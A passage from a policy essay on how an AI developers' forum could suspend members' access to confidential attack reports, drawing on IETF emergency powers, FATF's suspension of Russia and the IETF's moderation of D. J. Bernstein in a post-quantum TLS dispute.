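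The forum should be able to suspend the developer's access at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The IETF has an emergency power of this kind. The company that administers the IETF can restrict a participant if its lawyers advise that this is necessary, for instance after a credible threat to harm other participants. The company should tell the steering group as soon as possible, and the participant can ask the company's board for a review. The review's weakness is that the board belongs to the organisation that made the decision.

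An AI forum could do better with a few fixed limits. One officer might be allowed to suspend a developer's access to confidential material for up to 14 days, provided the developer received written reasons within two days and an outside panel heard its reply within ten. If the panel did nothing, the suspension would lapse. The developer would keep its other rights, and the forum would still send it any fix its users needed.

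The forum can act on weaker evidence in an emergency because a mistake does less harm. A 32 per cent chance that a developer is hostile is a poor reason to expel it, but it may be quite a good reason to withhold a dangerous report from it for a fortnight, since a leak is permanent and the developer can read the report later if the suspicion proves wrong.

Automatic expiry matters because temporary measures tend to last. Russia's suspension from FATF continues unless FATF acts to end it, and it has lasted more than three and a half years. Keeping a developer out of an AI forum for longer than 14 days should require a decision by the panel, based on evidence. A second suspension on the same facts should also need the panel's consent, or the officer could impose several in a row.

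Suspension can't recover a copied report, so the forum should still limit how much of the most dangerous material any member receives.

### Whether the power will reach dissenters

Some critics argue that a standards body should have no power to exclude, because members will eventually use it against people who disagree with them. A long dispute at the IETF gives this argument some support. It involves Daniel J. Bernstein, one of the cryptographers who tested the attack on the NSA's random-number generator, and the TLS draft whose author stepped aside as chair. The draft would let computers rely on a new encryption method, designed to resist quantum computers, without an older method as a backup.

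Bernstein says the NSA is driving the draft and that dropping the backup is dangerous. In June 2025 he complained that the two remaining chairs had wrongly declared a consensus to adopt the draft. An area director, one of the officials who supervise the working groups, declined to process this as a valid complaint, according to the IETF's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). In August Bernstein appealed to the steering group.

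On 17 October the chairs placed D. J. Bernstein's messages to the group under moderation for 30 days, Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports. IETF's *Notice of Moderation for Postings by D. J. Bernstein* cites continued disruptive behaviour after several public warnings. The chairs could have suspended him completely. Instead they promised to release any message that was on topic and not disruptive, though this could take up to two working days.

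Bernstein wrote the next month, in *NSA and IETF, part 4* (cr.yp.to blog, 2025), that IETF management had censored a new objection of his while the group was taking final comments on the draft. The argument was still going in July 2026. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, on the Cryptography mailing list, one participant said that Bernstein kept refusing to follow the rules for IETF lists, and compared him to a playground bully. Another replied that the chairs had acted over a footnote, and that silencing someone in the middle of a vote was "questionable at best". The footnote was probably a notice restricting reuse of his emails, since the October decision relied on an IETF statement about such notices.

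The chairs may well have been right about the rules. They warned Bernstein publicly and chose a mild measure with a fixed end. But he was challenging their decision, and they judged which of his messages the group would see promptly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the chairs were enforcing a rule or getting rid of a nuisance. An independent moderator might have held back the same messages and attracted much less suspicion.

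The IETF's new policy, published in February 2026, only partly deals with this. It requires the organisation to tell people at once when it restricts them, and to announce suspensions of more than 14 days to the group. Eggert and Lear list eight protections against censorship, including appeals and the rule that dissent alone is not disruption. But a working group's chairs normally act first, and the independent moderators should generally step in only if the chairs don't respond or the trouble spreads to several groups. Anyone suspended indefinitely must wait a year before asking to return, and can't appeal a refusal.

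The safeguards protect fairly well against crude abuse. A forum that followed all of them couldn't expel Meta for refusing to sign the EU code, let a competitor's vote decide the case, or refuse to tell a developer what it had done wrong. A developer that suffered one of these abuses could point to the rule the forum had broken, which would help its case with customers, regulators and possibly a court.

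Procedural safeguards do much less to prevent selective enforcement. Most members eventually break some small rule, such as by missing a deadline or quoting a confidential email, and a chair is more likely to notice when the member is annoying. Each case may look justified by itself. Publishing every complaint, including those the body dismissed, would let outsiders compare how it treated friends and critics, though a body with five cases in ten years would still give them very little to compare.

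The safeguards also can't stop a majority from writing bad criteria, or members from softening their objections for fear of a complaint. Both dangers grow as members have more to lose. A critic has little reason to stop arguing if it would lose only early access to some attack reports, but it may keep quiet if it could lose a certificate its customers require.
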